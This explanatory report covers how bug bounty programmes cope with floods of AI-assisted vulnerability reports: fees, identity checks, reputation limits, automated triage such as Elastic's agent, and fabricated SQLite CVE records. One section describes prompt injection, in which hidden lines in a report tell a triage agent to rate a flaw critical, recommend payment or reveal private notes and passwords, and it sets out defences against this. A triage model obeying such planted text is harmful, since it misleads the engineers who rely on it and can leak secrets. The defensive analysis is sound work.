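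### Did ending payments rescue curl?

curl's confirmed rate recovered within weeks of the last payment, which makes it tempting to credit the decision. In August 2025 Stenberg had expected little from it. On curl's mailing list (2025) he listed dropping the bounty as a possible step and added: "I suspect that it won't change things much."

In late February, after curl stopped paying rewards, he wrote that the "inflow tsunami has dried out substantially". But curl had also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub that month, and he suspected that the move explained part of the drop. Reports poured in again after the project returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards, so the lack of rewards alone had not caused the February drop.

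Confirmed vulnerabilities in curl multiplied after the project stopped paying for reports. Ending payments can deter false reports but can't produce true ones, so better models are the obvious explanation for the increase. Reports that were not vulnerabilities also rose, from about two a week in July 2025 to seven in April 2026. Lee dates the start of AI-driven volume at HackerOne to February 2026, the first month in which curl paid nothing.

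The end of payments might still explain why invented reports disappeared. If better models alone were responsible, programmes that kept paying should have seen the same improvement, and the evidence is mixed. HackerOne received 46,947 submissions in March 2026, of which about a quarter were valid and exploitable, according to The CyberSec Guru's *What Happened to HackerOne*. That is a higher share than curl's 15 per cent. But submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and most were false positives or poor AI-generated findings, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The cloud-software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April because of low-quality reports, and Google was still complaining in October that most reports were invalid.

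These figures don't measure the same thing. Google may count an ordinary bug as invalid, and by that standard 85 per cent of curl's reports would be invalid too. A fair test would compare the share of invented reports in paying and non-paying programmes on the same platform in the same month. HackerOne hosts both kinds and could run it. Until then, better models are the best explanation for the rise in real reports, and it is only a plausible guess that ending payments reduces false ones. A project that ends its bounty now should expect somewhat fewer false reports but no drop in valid ones.

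### Fees and deposits

"If we could, we would charge them for this waste of our time," Stenberg wrote in May 2025, in a post that Willison reproduced. When people took up the idea, he argued against it. Taking money from people in many countries is complicated, refunds and disputed card payments would create more work for the maintainers, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect a fee. Above all, a fee would deter some people with real findings, and he thought it hostile for an open project to ask for one. He has not ruled out a fee, though, since curl may need one later.

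A refundable deposit solves part of this problem, because an honest reporter who is right gets the money back. In July 2025, someone on the mailing list suggested an up-front bond and mentioned having reported several things as security issues that turned out not to be, usually after legitimate disagreement. If only confirmed security issues earned a refund, that person would have lost the deposit each time. Refunding it for any real defect would be fairer, since well over half of curl's reports in 2026 identified one. Refunding it for any good-faith report would be fairer still, but someone would have to judge good faith and handle appeals.

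The objection also came up in a thread that jnord posted on the discussion site Hacker News, where one participant argued that a finder who has to pay, with no guarantee of a refund, has less reason to tell the developers and more reason to sell the flaw elsewhere. Someone who had helped run a bug bounty replied that it had never aimed to keep flaws off the black market. The objection probably matters little for curl's typical low-severity flaw, which few criminals would buy, and more for the rare severe one.

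A deposit has a worse problem, which is the one Laurie and Clayton found in email. To make bulk submission unprofitable, the deposit must exceed

(*chance of payment* × *reward* − *cost of submitting*) / (1 − *chance of payment*).

With a reward of $1,843 and a cost of $3 per report, the deposit needed to deter a submitter is $16 if one report in a hundred succeeds, $94 if one in twenty does, and $322 at curl's current success rate of 15 per cent. As the tools improve, the deposit needed to deter their users will exceed what a student can afford. When submitters succeed that often, a programme might do better to charge for checking reports than to try to deter them. At curl's 2025 figures of 1.5 to 12 person-hours per report and $60 an hour, the full charge would be $90 to $720, which a student can't afford either.

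### Identity checks and bans

curl's policy is to ban anyone who submits AI slop and ridicule them publicly. Stenberg knew the limits of this. Banned users could open a new account the following week, he wrote in July 2025, and there seemed to be a thousand more behind each of them. The newcomer bears more of the risk than the bulk submitter, who has no name to lose. Stenberg himself thought that many bad reporters sincerely believed they were helping.

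A ban should depend on the quality of a report rather than on whether the reporter used AI. When Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, announced instant bans for bad reports in May 2025, he asked every reporter whether they had used AI, and said that curl had not yet seen a single valid report made with its help. A year later he described a flood of high-quality reports from researchers who used AI extensively. His rule survived because it applied to bad reports, while a ban on AI use would have kept many real flaws from reaching the project.

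Identity checks make bans harder to escape. Bugcrowd bans accounts that farm submissions or send ten or more invalid reports. In May 2026 it also began requiring proof of identity from anyone submitting to its managed bounty programmes. It had found that much of the noise came from new and rotating accounts, along with "sock puppets", extra accounts that one person used to evade enforcement or spread out submissions. It also requires a CAPTCHA on every report.

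HackerOne introduced its own ID verification requirement between July and September 2026. It hopes to reduce low-quality submissions and tie researchers' reputations to real people, according to Cyber Security News' *HackerOne Requires ID Verification for Bug Bounty Program Submissions*. Financial regulation already required researchers to prove their identity before collecting a reward, so the new check adds little burden for those who expected payment. It most affects people whose reports don't earn rewards, including beginners as well as bulk submitters.

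HackerOne's *ID Verification* describes a check run by the company Veriff, which needs a photograph of a physical passport, identity card, residence permit or driving licence, and sometimes a selfie. Each person can submit from only one profile, and the check expires after a year. HackerOne grants no exceptions to people whose documents Veriff doesn't support, so talented researchers from some countries can't take part. Anyone under 18 has to ask the support team for an alternative. A fair number of security researchers habitually use a VPN, which hides an internet connection's origin, and they have to switch it off for the check.

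The more serious drawback is the loss of privacy. HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* encourage people who want to stay anonymous to submit under a pseudonym. They still can, because programme teams don't see the verification, but HackerOne and Veriff now know who they are. That could be enough to stop someone from reporting if their employer or government might punish them for probing software.

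Programmes that pay nothing are exempt, so such people can still submit reports to them. The exemption also means the rule presumably doesn't protect curl, which has dropped its rewards. The check can't reduce the number of real people who each send a few bad reports under their own names.

### Track records and submission limits

Bug bounties have a counterpart to the reputation-based price that Liu and Camp suggest. HackerOne calculates a Signal score from the outcomes of a researcher's reports over the past year, and a programme can set the minimum Signal it will accept, from −1.0 to 7.0. According to HackerOne's *Signal Requirements*, the usual setting of 0.0 excludes people with a net negative record, and few active researchers score above 3.0.

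Anyone who doesn't meet a programme's requirements gets three trial reports to share across all such programmes. A programme can set a lower limit on how many are open with it at once, or allow none. If any of their reports reaches the "triaged" or "resolved" stage, the allowance returns to three immediately. Otherwise, they wait 90 days after the third report for more.

A researcher whose reports each have a 50 per cent chance of success has an 88 per cent chance that at least one of the three succeeds. That chance falls to 39 per cent if each report has a 15 per cent chance of success, and to 3 per cent for the bulk submitter in the example. Of the controls described so far, this one separates honest newcomers from careless bulk submitters with the least burden, since it requires no money or documents.

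Pausing submissions also causes complaints. HackerOne's *Restricted from Submissions* answers questions that suggest what bothers researchers: why the wait is now 90 days instead of 30, whether the pause is a ban, and whether being paused right after a third report is a mistake. On the longer wait, HackerOne says that people who find real issues never need to sit through it.

A report closed as "informative" doesn't restore the sender's allowance, even if it describes a real defect. Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to post low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in its public issue tracker on GitHub, and it closes as informative any that arrive through HackerOne. A newcomer who finds a real medium-severity flaw in curl and sends it to HackerOne therefore gets no credit there, unless the team has first marked it as triaged. Programmes that move reports elsewhere for their own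 convenience should check how the closing label affects the sender.

Stenberg said in 2025 that he would like to require a certain reputation from submitters, but that HackerOne had no such setting. HackerOne's undated earlier post, *Improving Public Bug Bounty Programs with Signal Requirements*, describes one with a "Strict" option. He may have meant that this setting still let newcomers in through trial reports, as he wanted people to be rejected before they submitted. Another list member had pointed out that people with a bad score could start again from zero, and proposed requiring a score above zero.

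The JavaScript platform Node.js received over 30 reports between 15 December 2025 and 15 January 2026, more than its team could handle. It set a minimum Signal, HackerOne's reputation score, of 1.0, but still let newcomers submit a limited number of reports. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) explains that from 19 February the project stopped taking reports through HackerOne from newcomers without a score. They must now send a private message to a security steward on the chat service Slack. This extra step will deter careless newcomers but not determined ones. However, the stewards then have to handle strangers' reports in a chat window, without a tracker or a score.

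Limits on volume work best when they apply only to people with poor records. Bugcrowd's *Submission Limit* allows six reports a week from accounts whose accuracy over 90 days is below 50 per cent. Few people working by hand would notice this limit, but a bulk submitter would need more than 33 weeks to send 200 reports. A limit that applies regardless of record is riskier. Apple's cap on open reports, for example, delayed Bynario's report of a flaw in Screen Sharing.

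### Invitation-only programmes

An invitation-only programme shuts out all bulk submitters, but also newcomers. GitHub tries to avoid excluding newcomers by running a public programme alongside a permanent invitation-only one. Anyone can enter the public programme, subject to a minimum Signal and trial reports. According to GitHub (2026), researchers qualify for the invitation-only programme, which offers faster responses and much higher rewards, with one critical, two high, four medium or seven low severity findings.

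| Severity | Public programme | Invitation only |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

The gap between public and invited rewards works as an entry fee that people pay out of their earnings. A newcomer who qualifies with four medium findings gets $8,000 for work that would have earned an invited researcher $30,000, and so gives up $22,000 to get in. Nobody pays in advance, and a person who finds nothing real pays nothing and never qualifies. The lower public rewards also reduce what a bulk submitter gains from each report.

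It is less certain that $2,000 is enough to attract someone who can find four such flaws. Strong newcomers may prefer a programme that pays in full from the first report, in which case GitHub's invited group will slowly shrink. Members of private programmes also give up some freedom to publish, which is a real loss for researchers who need published work to get a job. HackerOne's standards impose strict non-disclosure by default and advise anyone who intends to make findings public not to join.

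## Testing a vulnerability report before an engineer takes it up

Entry controls reduce the number of reports, but any programme that admits newcomers will still receive wrong ones. An engineer takes half an hour to an hour to check each report by hand, which costs $30 to $60. Software can run some of the checks for less than a cent, so it makes sense to run those first and bring in the engineer last.

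| Check | Cost per report | If the report fails |
|---|---|---|
| It has the required fields | Almost nothing | Ask the sender to complete it |
| The named function and version exist | Almost nothing | Ask once, then close |
| Nobody has reported the flaw before | Cents | Link it to the earlier report |
| The attacker gains something new | $0.50–1.15 | Treat it as an ordinary bug or as intended behaviour |
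| The flaw occurs on an isolated machine | $0.80–4.90 | Ask for a better demonstration |
| An engineer agrees | $30–60 | Close it and give the reason |

The prices for the attacker and reproduction checks come from Elastic's automated triage system. The lower price covers everything the system does before it runs any code.

### Fields, names and duplicates

Some missing fields matter more than others. In *Copilot or Culprit?*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 120,918 bug reports, not only security ones, from 101 open-source projects. Among reports that maintainers had ruled on, those that didn't name the affected component had about a third lower odds of being valid. Leaving out either the conditions that trigger the bug or the steps to reproduce it lowered the odds by about a fifth. Leaving out the reporter's software environment made no measurable difference.

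A form should therefore require the component, the version, the exact input and what happened. About 45 per cent of the judged reports without reproduction steps were valid, so a missing field should lead to a question rather than automatic rejection.

This check will catch fewer bad reports as more senders use AI, because models are good at filling in forms. Liu and colleagues rated half of the AI-involved reports as highly complete, compared with a third of the others, but maintainers confirmed reports from both groups at about the same rate. The fields are still worth requiring because the later checks need them.

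Next, software can download the release named in the report and search it for the function. This would have caught the SQLite record whose stated version did not yet contain the code. The function may have been renamed in a later release, or the sender may have mistyped its name, so it is fair to ask the sender one question before closing the report. Passing the check proves little, since the one completely wrong report in curl's November batch concerned real code but had its logic backwards.

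Duplicate reports have become harder to spot. Stenberg has noticed that curl now gets very detailed duplicates, which he takes as a sign of AI because people writing by hand would not produce them. HackerOne's *Agentic Signal Enrichment* describes a tool that compares a new report's text and any screenshots with every earlier report, then suggests likely matches to a person.

A report that closely matches an earlier one can still describe a new flaw. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that when curl announces a fix, many researchers use AI tools to look for similar mistakes or gaps in the fix. Their reports resemble the old one but may describe a flaw that is still unfixed. In *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage*, Nitu describes a stricter rule that he built into a triage system at the software company Splunk. A report counts as a duplicate only if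 it shares both the root cause and the affected operation with an earlier one.

Developers often fix flaws without leaving a public record. Ding, Dong and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* that a model that has had access to the fix can present the old flaw as new, and a search of past reports will find nothing. Testing the current version would show that the flaw is gone.

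### Whether the attacker gains anything

A report can be accurate in every detail and still not describe a vulnerability. Elastic's system identifies the realistic attacker, then checks whether that person already has equivalent access and whether the attack needs an unusual configuration. For example, an administrator gains nothing by using a flaw to read records they can already open. Elastic treats a single crafted request that crashes a server as a real fault, but its programme excludes attacks that overwhelm a server with thousands of requests. About 40 per cent of the denial-of-service reports Elastic receives describe such floods.

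Liu and colleagues found that about a quarter of the AI-involved reports that maintainers rejected described intended behaviour, and nearly as many fell outside the project's scope. A model can't spot these cases from the report alone because it also needs information about what the product is for.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, collected 9,942 public HackerOne reports, of which 86 per cent were valid, and asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge whether the reports in a test set were valid. It accepted 91 per cent of the valid reports but caught only 28 per cent of the invalid ones. Its overall accuracy was 82 per cent, which is worse than calling every report valid.

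The researchers then took reports about leaked information, the most common type, and showed the model up to three similar past reports, with the reason for any rejection. It caught 86 per cent of the invalid reports, up from 29, and still accepted 89 per cent of the valid ones. Giving it the programme's list of eligible products instead didn't help. GPT-5 is more than a year old and newer models probably do better unaided, but they still need information about a programme's particular rules.

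Models also tend to accept the reporter's view of how severe a flaw is. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) gave eight models 240 reports for which the supplier and the finder had already agreed on a CVSS severity score. With the best prompts, the models put just under half of the reports in the right severity band, while answering "medium" every time would have got 39 per cent right. Every combination of model and prompt overrated the severity of at least 45 per cent of the reports.

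Those were mostly older models, but a frontier model made a similar mistake. One report showed that a user could change an account's email address without a password. The model inferred a complete account takeover, which the reporter had never claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. When the researchers rewrote the report to separate the reporter's claims from the observed effect, the same model scored it 4.2. They tried this on only four reports, so the evidence is thin, but it is easy to give a form separate boxes for "what happened" and "what this could lead to".

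### Reproducing the flaw

The tester should build the program from its official release, because a ready-made package from the sender could contain an altered copy. The test should run on a disposable machine that holds nothing valuable.

AI tools have made demonstrations much easier to produce. Stenberg says the tools often write good ones, which used to be a complicated part of a reporter's work. Their demonstrations still need checking. In the study by Liu and colleagues, maintainers rejected 8 of the 34 demonstrations that were openly AI-made (24 per cent), compared with 5 per cent of the rest. A crash can also mislead, because the test may call a function in a way that no real program would. After a successful reproduction, the tester therefore needs to ask again what the attacker gains.

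A failed reproduction doesn't show that the report is false. HackerOne's reproduction agent returns a verdict of successful, unsuccessful or inconclusive. It handles flaws such as injected scripts and exposed passwords, and only on targets that a web browser can reach without logging in. It marks anything else inconclusive, so it would not help with a report of a memory error in curl.

A fuzzer, a standard testing tool, runs a program on masses of varied inputs and waits for a crash. It may never try the particular input that triggers a flaw, so the absence of a crash doesn't refute a report. Ding and colleagues point out that a dishonest sender could exploit such gaps. The sender could describe an imaginary memory error that no tool can rule out.

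Triage systems have to decide who must prove a report right or wrong. Nitu's system calls a report a duplicate or a false positive only when it has positive proof, and otherwise leaves the verdict open. This helps keep real flaws from being dismissed, but a flood of claims that can't be disproved would leave engineers with a backlog of open cases. A programme can avoid this by returning such reports to their senders as "not yet shown", without a penalty, and reopening them if a working demonstration arrives.

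### The engineer's decision

If the earlier checks worked, the engineer starts with a tested claim. Since October, curl has also labelled each public report as awaiting assessment, not a vulnerability, low severity or medium severity, and anyone can object to the label. Stenberg admits that this doesn't reduce the work per report, but he hopes to share it among more people.

Senders could do much of this testing themselves. Before Liu and colleagues submitted 53 reports of bugs that AI had found, they reran each test on the latest version of the software, and colleagues checked that the test used the software properly. By the time of the write-up, maintainers had ruled on 39 of the reports and accepted 37. Few bulk submitters will take that much trouble, but a programme can ask for the evidence these checks produce, such as the exact command and its output.

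### Why "was this written by AI?" is the wrong test

Asking who wrote a report may take less work than testing it, but the answer can't separate curl's recent valid reports from the invalid ones, because all of them have involved AI.

Early detectors of machine-written text were also unreliable. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61 per cent of the essays as machine-written. Human-written vulnerability reports run a similar risk because they follow templates and repeat standard phrases, and these detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of machine writing.

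Detection of AI-written text has since become very accurate. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested current models on more than 36,000 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97 per cent of the fully AI-written documents and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written ones. The models were also about 90 per cent accurate at judging whether a person or an AI had come up with the ideas.

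A programme that rejected reports of flaws found with AI would be making a mistake even if it could detect them perfectly, because it would throw out valid reports. Stenberg says that Luna Tong, a researcher at Anthropic, found one of curl's worst flaws in years with the company's AI scanner.

AI detectors can also make a researcher who uses AI to tidy up second-language English look more suspicious than a dishonest one who disguises AI-written text. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had a model polish the abstracts of 642 academic papers. Two commercial detectors flagged between 38 and 80 per cent of the polished abstracts, depending on the detector and the age of the papers. The detectors caught fewer than 4 per cent of AI-written versions after the researchers ran them through a "humanizer", a program that disguises machine prose.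 Newer detectors may resist humanizers better.

A programme that asks a model who wrote a vulnerability report could also expose people who chose to report under a pseudonym. In experiments by Desai and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the account behind 69 per cent of comments by very active Reddit users, given only the text of each comment.

It helps to know what the sender used AI for. Liu and colleagues found that reports were no more or less likely to be valid when the sender had used AI to write the text, but the odds of being valid were more than twice as high when the sender had used it to reproduce the bug.

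### What a 90 per cent screen does

Email providers once had a similar sorting problem. The first statistical spam filters, which Mehran Sahami and colleagues described in 1998 and the programmer Paul Graham popularised in 2002, counted how often each word appeared in known spam and in wanted mail. If "mortgage" appeared in 20 per cent of spam and 1 per cent of wanted mail, seeing it multiplied the odds that a message was spam by twenty. The filters combined the evidence from the most informative words and set aside any message whose odds passed a threshold. When spammers changed their wording, users marked the new messages as junk and the filters learned the new words.

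Counting words works badly for vulnerability reports, because true and false ones now use the same words. The arithmetic of odds still applies, so a screen with high accuracy can give disappointing results.

Suppose a screen correctly classifies 90 per cent of valid reports and 90 per cent of invalid ones. If 5 per cent of reports are valid, the odds that a new one is valid are 1 to 19. A valid report is nine times as likely as an invalid one to pass the screen, so the odds that a report that passes is valid are 9 to 19, a probability of slightly less than one in three. The table shows what happens to 1,000 reports, assuming each discarded report saves an engineer half an hour.

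| | 5% valid | 15% valid |
|---|---|---|
| Valid reports passed | 45 | 135 |
| Invalid reports passed | 95 | 85 |
| Valid reports discarded | 5 | 15 |
| Valid share of what passes | 32% | 61% |
| Engineer's hours saved | 430 | 390 |
| Hours saved per valid report discarded | 86 | 26 |

When the confirmed rate rises from 5 to 15 per cent, the screen throws away three times as many real flaws and saves less time. The engineer who reads what passes will think that the screen has improved, because most of those reports are now real. curl's confirmed rate rose this much within months. A team that set up a screen during a flood of invalid reports should therefore reconsider it when the confirmed rate rises.

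Few screens have published error rates for both valid and invalid reports. GPT-5 classified close to 90 per cent of each correctly when Zheng and colleagues gave it examples, though only for reports about leaked information. Without the examples, at its measured error rates, in a queue of 1,000 reports with 50 valid ones, it would pass 46 of those and 689 invalid ones. The engineer would save about 130 hours, but only 6 per cent of the remaining reports would be valid.

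Two screens can do better than one if the programme closes a report only when both reject it. If 5 per cent of the 1,000 reports were valid, and each screen were right 90 per cent of the time and made its mistakes independently, the two would close 770 reports and pass the other 230 to the next check. They would lose about one real flaw for every 2,000 reports screened. Real screens share some of their mistakes, especially if they run on the same model. Nitu's system has two AI reviewers work separately, on different models where possible. If they disagree and the evidence doesn't settle the matter, the system posts no verdict.

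### Elastic's triage agent

Elastic has published one of the fullest accounts of such a system. An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude works through each report in eight stages. It summarises the claim, judges whether it describes a security problem, and works out what a realistic attacker would gain. It then checks that Elastic still supports the product version, calculates a severity score, and decides whether a machine could reproduce the flaw. Finally, it makes a recommendation and looks for signs that it has merely repeated the reporter's view.

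A reviewer with separate instructions then checks the agent's result. It reads the original report and scores its severity before it sees the agent's analysis, then agrees, corrects details or disagrees. If it disagrees, the process stops and an engineer sees both opinions. In tests, this review caught errors in about 15 per cent of cases, such as inflated severity scores and product features that the agent had mistaken for flaws.

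Elastic added these safeguards because early versions had adopted the report's language without checking it in more than 30 per cent of analyses. The company calls this the largest single source of triage errors by both people and machines. An analyst who reads "critical" at the top of a report starts by looking for a serious flaw.

To tune the agent, Elastic ran it on old reports and compared its recommendations with the engineers' decisions. After each run on a sample of 300, the team examined the mistakes and added rules. Five rounds raised accuracy from 75 to 84 per cent. Precision, the share of reports accepted by the agent that engineers had also accepted, rose from 52 to 68 per cent. Running the agent on the full set of more than 3,300 reports revealed problems that had not shown up in the sample. For example, the agent was too quick to reject reports of cross-site scripting, in which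 an attacker plants code in a web page that others will open. New rules also sometimes made the model follow the old ones less closely.

In the end, the agent agreed with engineers on 85 per cent of 764 reports with known outcomes. How good that is depends on how many of those reports engineers had accepted, a figure Elastic doesn't give. If they had accepted 15 per cent, a program that rejected everything would have scored just as well.

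The figures for the sample of 300 also omit the share of real flaws that the agent would have rejected. That share could vary widely with an accuracy of 84 per cent and a precision of 68 per cent. If engineers accepted 20 of every 100 reports, the agent found only about 8 of those 20, but if they accepted 30, it found about 26. Anyone who buys or builds such a system should ask for this figure.

The engineers' decisions aren't always right, either. Zheng and colleagues looked at 259 pairs of nearly identical HackerOne reports that received different verdicts. In 60 per cent of pairs the reporter with the higher reputation got the better verdict, and in 25 per cent the one with the lower reputation did. Some pairs went to different companies, which may have had good reasons to disagree. But a system that copies past decisions will also copy any favouritism in them. For a similar reason, Nitu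 refuses to quote a figure such as "99% confidence" and asks what the confidence is in. He counts reversed verdicts, reopened cases and wrongly matched duplicates instead.

Elastic found that adding the historical acceptance rate for each type of flaw improved the agent's accuracy more than any other change. The agent requires stronger evidence for types that engineers have rarely accepted. Spam filters use the same arithmetic, and any screen tuned to an old confirmed rate becomes less accurate when the true rate changes. If better tools start finding real flaws of a type that used to produce mostly false reports, the agent will be too sceptical until someone updates the rates.

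A typical report costs about $2 to process. About 30 per cent of reports pass the analysis and can go on to a second machine, which installs the product and follows the reporter's steps. About half of those attempts confirm the flaw. Many of the rest fail because the researcher tested an old version or because the behaviour is normal for that configuration.

Elastic's article gives two different figures for the share of reports that reach reproduction. The cost table has about 30 per cent of all reports. Elsewhere, the article gives about 40 per cent of the reports that pass analysis, which would be only 12 per cent of the total. Out of 1,000 reports, reproduction would confirm about 150 flaws under the first figure or about 60 under the second.

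Having an agent analyze 1,000 vulnerability reports costs about $2,000. If an engineer needs five minutes to read each analysis, that adds 83 hours and $5,000 in wages. Checking all the reports by hand would cost $30,000 to $60,000. Most of the saving depends on engineers trusting the analysis enough to read it quickly, which is a risk if the agent is confidently wrong.

The agent now handles new reports, but Elastic has not yet published its accuracy on them. The live queue also differs from the historical one, because HackerOne's own AI screens reports first and Elastic's agent receives only those that pass.

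### Closing reports without a person

HackerOne lets software close some reports. According to HackerOne's *How Hai Triage Works*, an agent examines a new report, usually within 5 to 15 minutes, then sends it to the validation team, passes it to a human analyst for a first look, or acts alone if it is confident enough. When acting alone, it can ask the sender for more information or close the report as a duplicate, informative, spam or not applicable. HackerOne's signal enrichment tool, a separate product, suggests duplicates but leaves every closure to a person.

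According to Lee, agents were processing close to half of HackerOne's reports by November 2026. He says they are at least as accurate as human analysts on these simpler verdicts, and that the company introduced automatic closure gradually, after the agents had outperformed its baseline. He doesn't publish the error rate. Half of March's volume of about 47,000 reports would be 23,500, so an error rate of 1 per cent would mean about 235 wrong outcomes a month.

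A researcher who disagrees can send a closed report back to a person by commenting on it, and programmes can reopen any report. Appealing is free and takes one sentence. Experienced researchers will argue for a report they believe in, but a newcomer may assume the platform is right and leave. If the flaw was real, the company would never learn of the mistake.

Wrongly closing a report also harms the reporter. According to Zheng and colleagues, HackerOne deducts 5 reputation points for a report closed as "not applicable" and 10 for one closed as "spam". A newcomer also loses one of the three trial reports.

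Counting successful appeals will understate how many valid reports were wrongly closed. It is better for an engineer to recheck a random sample of all closed reports, whether or not anyone complained. If 300 rechecks turn up no valid report, the true error rate is very probably below 1 per cent. At half an hour each, those rechecks take 150 hours, which a large platform can easily spare. A small project could check 30, but finding no valid report among them would rule out only error rates above about 10 per cent.

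### Instructions hidden in a report

Some people who submit reports will try to give orders to the triage agent that reads them. A language model receives both its operator's instructions and the report as text, so it can mistake one for the other. A sender might hide a line in the report, an attachment or a linked page that tells the agent to rate the flaw critical and recommend payment. Other hidden instructions might ask for the programme's private notes or passwords. This is called *prompt injection*, and Elastic considers it the most likely attack on its system because it takes no special access.

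The obvious defence is to tell the model to ignore such instructions. Nitu's system has a rule that everything in a report is evidence and can't change the procedure or decide the report's verdict. The rule is good, but it works only as long as the model follows it.

Elastic's main defence is to limit what the agent can do, an approach that doesn't depend on the model obeying its instructions. The agent can only write its analysis to a storage area. Separate software then posts the analysis as a comment that only Elastic's staff can see, using a HackerOne password that the agent never receives. Even if a hidden instruction takes over the agent completely, the agent can't send a message or approve a bounty. An engineer decides whether to reply to the researcher or open a ticket.

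It can still produce a misleading analysis that the engineer might believe. The reviewing pass gives some protection, but it reads the same report and might be misled in the same way. The engineer's best safeguard is evidence the sender couldn't have written, such as the output from reproducing the vulnerability on Elastic's own machine.

Reproducing a reported vulnerability also carries a risk, because it means running a stranger's code. Elastic does this on a separate machine from the one that analyses reports. The test program has no internet access and gets one processor core, a small amount of memory and five minutes. The machine is deleted within half an hour, so nothing planted during one test can affect the next. Past verdicts do not feed back into the agent's rules, so senders cannot gradually shift its judgement with carefully chosen reports. Elastic plans to add such feedback and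 will then need another defence against this manipulation.

These limits will also cause tests to miss some real flaws. A fault that appears only after an hour of heavy traffic won't appear in a five-minute test, so the tester should record the result as inconclusive.

An attacker could also send invented reports just to raise the programme's costs. Generating 1,000 of them at a cent and a half each costs $15. If all of them reached reproduction at the top of Elastic's price range, processing them would cost about $6,000. That is far less than the engineers' time would have cost, but 400 times what the attacker spent. A programme that automates its checks still needs to limit how many reports one person can send.

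## Judging a newly published CVE record

An engineer triaging a report can question the sender and test the product, but someone reading a new CVE record usually has only a short description, a severity score and a link or two, and may have to decide the same day whether to act on it. The fabricated SQLite records of July 2026 are the best case to learn from, because people at several organisations wrote down what they did and when.

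### From a new GitHub account to a government advisory

Only three people maintain SQLite, which is built into phones, browsers and aircraft, according to Voss in *Six Bugs That Never Existed*. The maintainers aren't a CVE Numbering Authority, so anyone can apply for an identifier for a flaw in SQLite through MITRE's public form, which Berger points out has no real identity check. MITRE reserved one such identifier on 7 June, according to *CVE-2026-51297* (2026), a page kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident-response centre.

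In late July a newly created GitHub account posted 55 advisories, many about SQLite and others about the image library libraw and the audio software ESP32-audioI2S (Coopersmith, 2026, *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*). A CVE record has to cite a public page, and the records in this case cited the account's own advisories.

MITRE published the first of them on Monday 27 July. The records give the time as midnight, but this is unreliable because MITRE has since acknowledged wrong publication times in 87 per cent of its recent records (Gooding, 2026, *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*). At 16:01 UTC that day, software at Red Hat copied CVE-2026-51302 into the company's tracker as *Bug 2507543* (Red Hat, 2026). A minute later it copied CVE-2026-51303 as *Bug 2507555* (Red Hat, 2026), which later gained five dependent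 tickets. The NVD soon showed critical ratings, and CISA, which adds scores and product details to other organisations' records, agreed with them.

On Tuesday the Fedora packager Petr Khartskhaev closed his ticket with the verdict that two of the records were bogus, but they stayed published.

On Wednesday morning the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NL) reported in advisory *NCSC-2026-0268* (2026) that the "SQLite Consortium" had fixed the flaw and released updates. There was no flaw, and no updates had been released. A few hours later SQLite's lead developer, Hipp, wrote that reputable analysts had been emailing him since the morning about fictitious records.

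JFrog published its findings on Thursday, after Berger had seen Red Hat's score for CVE-2026-51302 fall from 10.0 to 7.6 overnight. The CVE Program held an online forum on AI-enabled discovery the same day. According to the program's notes (CVE Program, 2026), Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, described reports that refer to files and functions that do not exist. The SQLite records, which had the same fault, were still live.

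MITRE rejected CVE-2026-51297 on Friday at 14:34 UTC, just under four days after Red Hat's first import, and seems to have rejected the whole batch that day. Hipp credited pressure from other people because, he wrote, MITRE ignores what SQLite's developers tell it. On Monday 3 August the Dutch centre struck out its advisory and added that a language model had very probably hallucinated the vulnerability.

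In its wider audit, JFrog found that 54 of the 55 advisories were invented. The other described a real bug, but its details were unreliable. If MITRE included that one in its mass rejection, a real bug lost its identifier.

### Two claims compared with the code

Both records below describe a *use-after-free*, an error in which a program frees a block of memory and then keeps using it.

According to the advisory for CVE-2026-51302, the function `sqlite3ReleaseTempReg` in SQLite 3.41 frees memory that a second function, `exprComputeOperands`, then reads. SQLite 3.41.0 doesn't contain the second function, which the developers added in mid-2025. The first exists but doesn't free memory. It returns the number of a temporary storage slot to a list of numbers that SQLite can reuse. When Berger's team ran the supplied query, it finished normally.

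The advisory for CVE-2026-51296 places the error at lines 3555 and 3575 of `json.c`, but in SQLite 3.41.0 that file ends at line 2706. The function in question is roughly 2,000 lines above the cited lines, and JFrog found no memory error there.

Khartskhaev noted in Nair's ticket that the line numbers fit the newest version, 3.53.4, so the advisory seems to combine recent code with an old version number. He then read the recent code and found that the function exits immediately after each release of memory, so it can't use that memory again. This second step is easy to skip, but a checker who dismissed an advisory just because its lines don't exist in the stated release would also dismiss a real flaw reported with the wrong version number.

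### Five checks for any new record

The same tests work on records about other software.

| Check | What the SQLite records showed | Why a true record might fail |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor confirms the flaw | SQLite's security page did not confirm them | The vendor is slow, disagrees or no longer exists |
| A code change fixes it | CVE-2026-51303 had a supposed fix in version 3.51.3, but the relevant file had not changed | Nobody has fixed it yet, or the code is private |
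| The versions agree | Line numbers from 3.53 in a claim about 3.41 | The finder tested one version and named another |
| The code exists | A missing function, and line 3555 of a 2,706-line file | The function has a different name in that release |
| The flaw reproduces | None of the six supplied inputs caused a crash | The test lacks a necessary setting |

If the vendor has confirmed the flaw and released a fix, most readers can install the fix and skip the other checks, which are for records the vendor has denied or not commented on.

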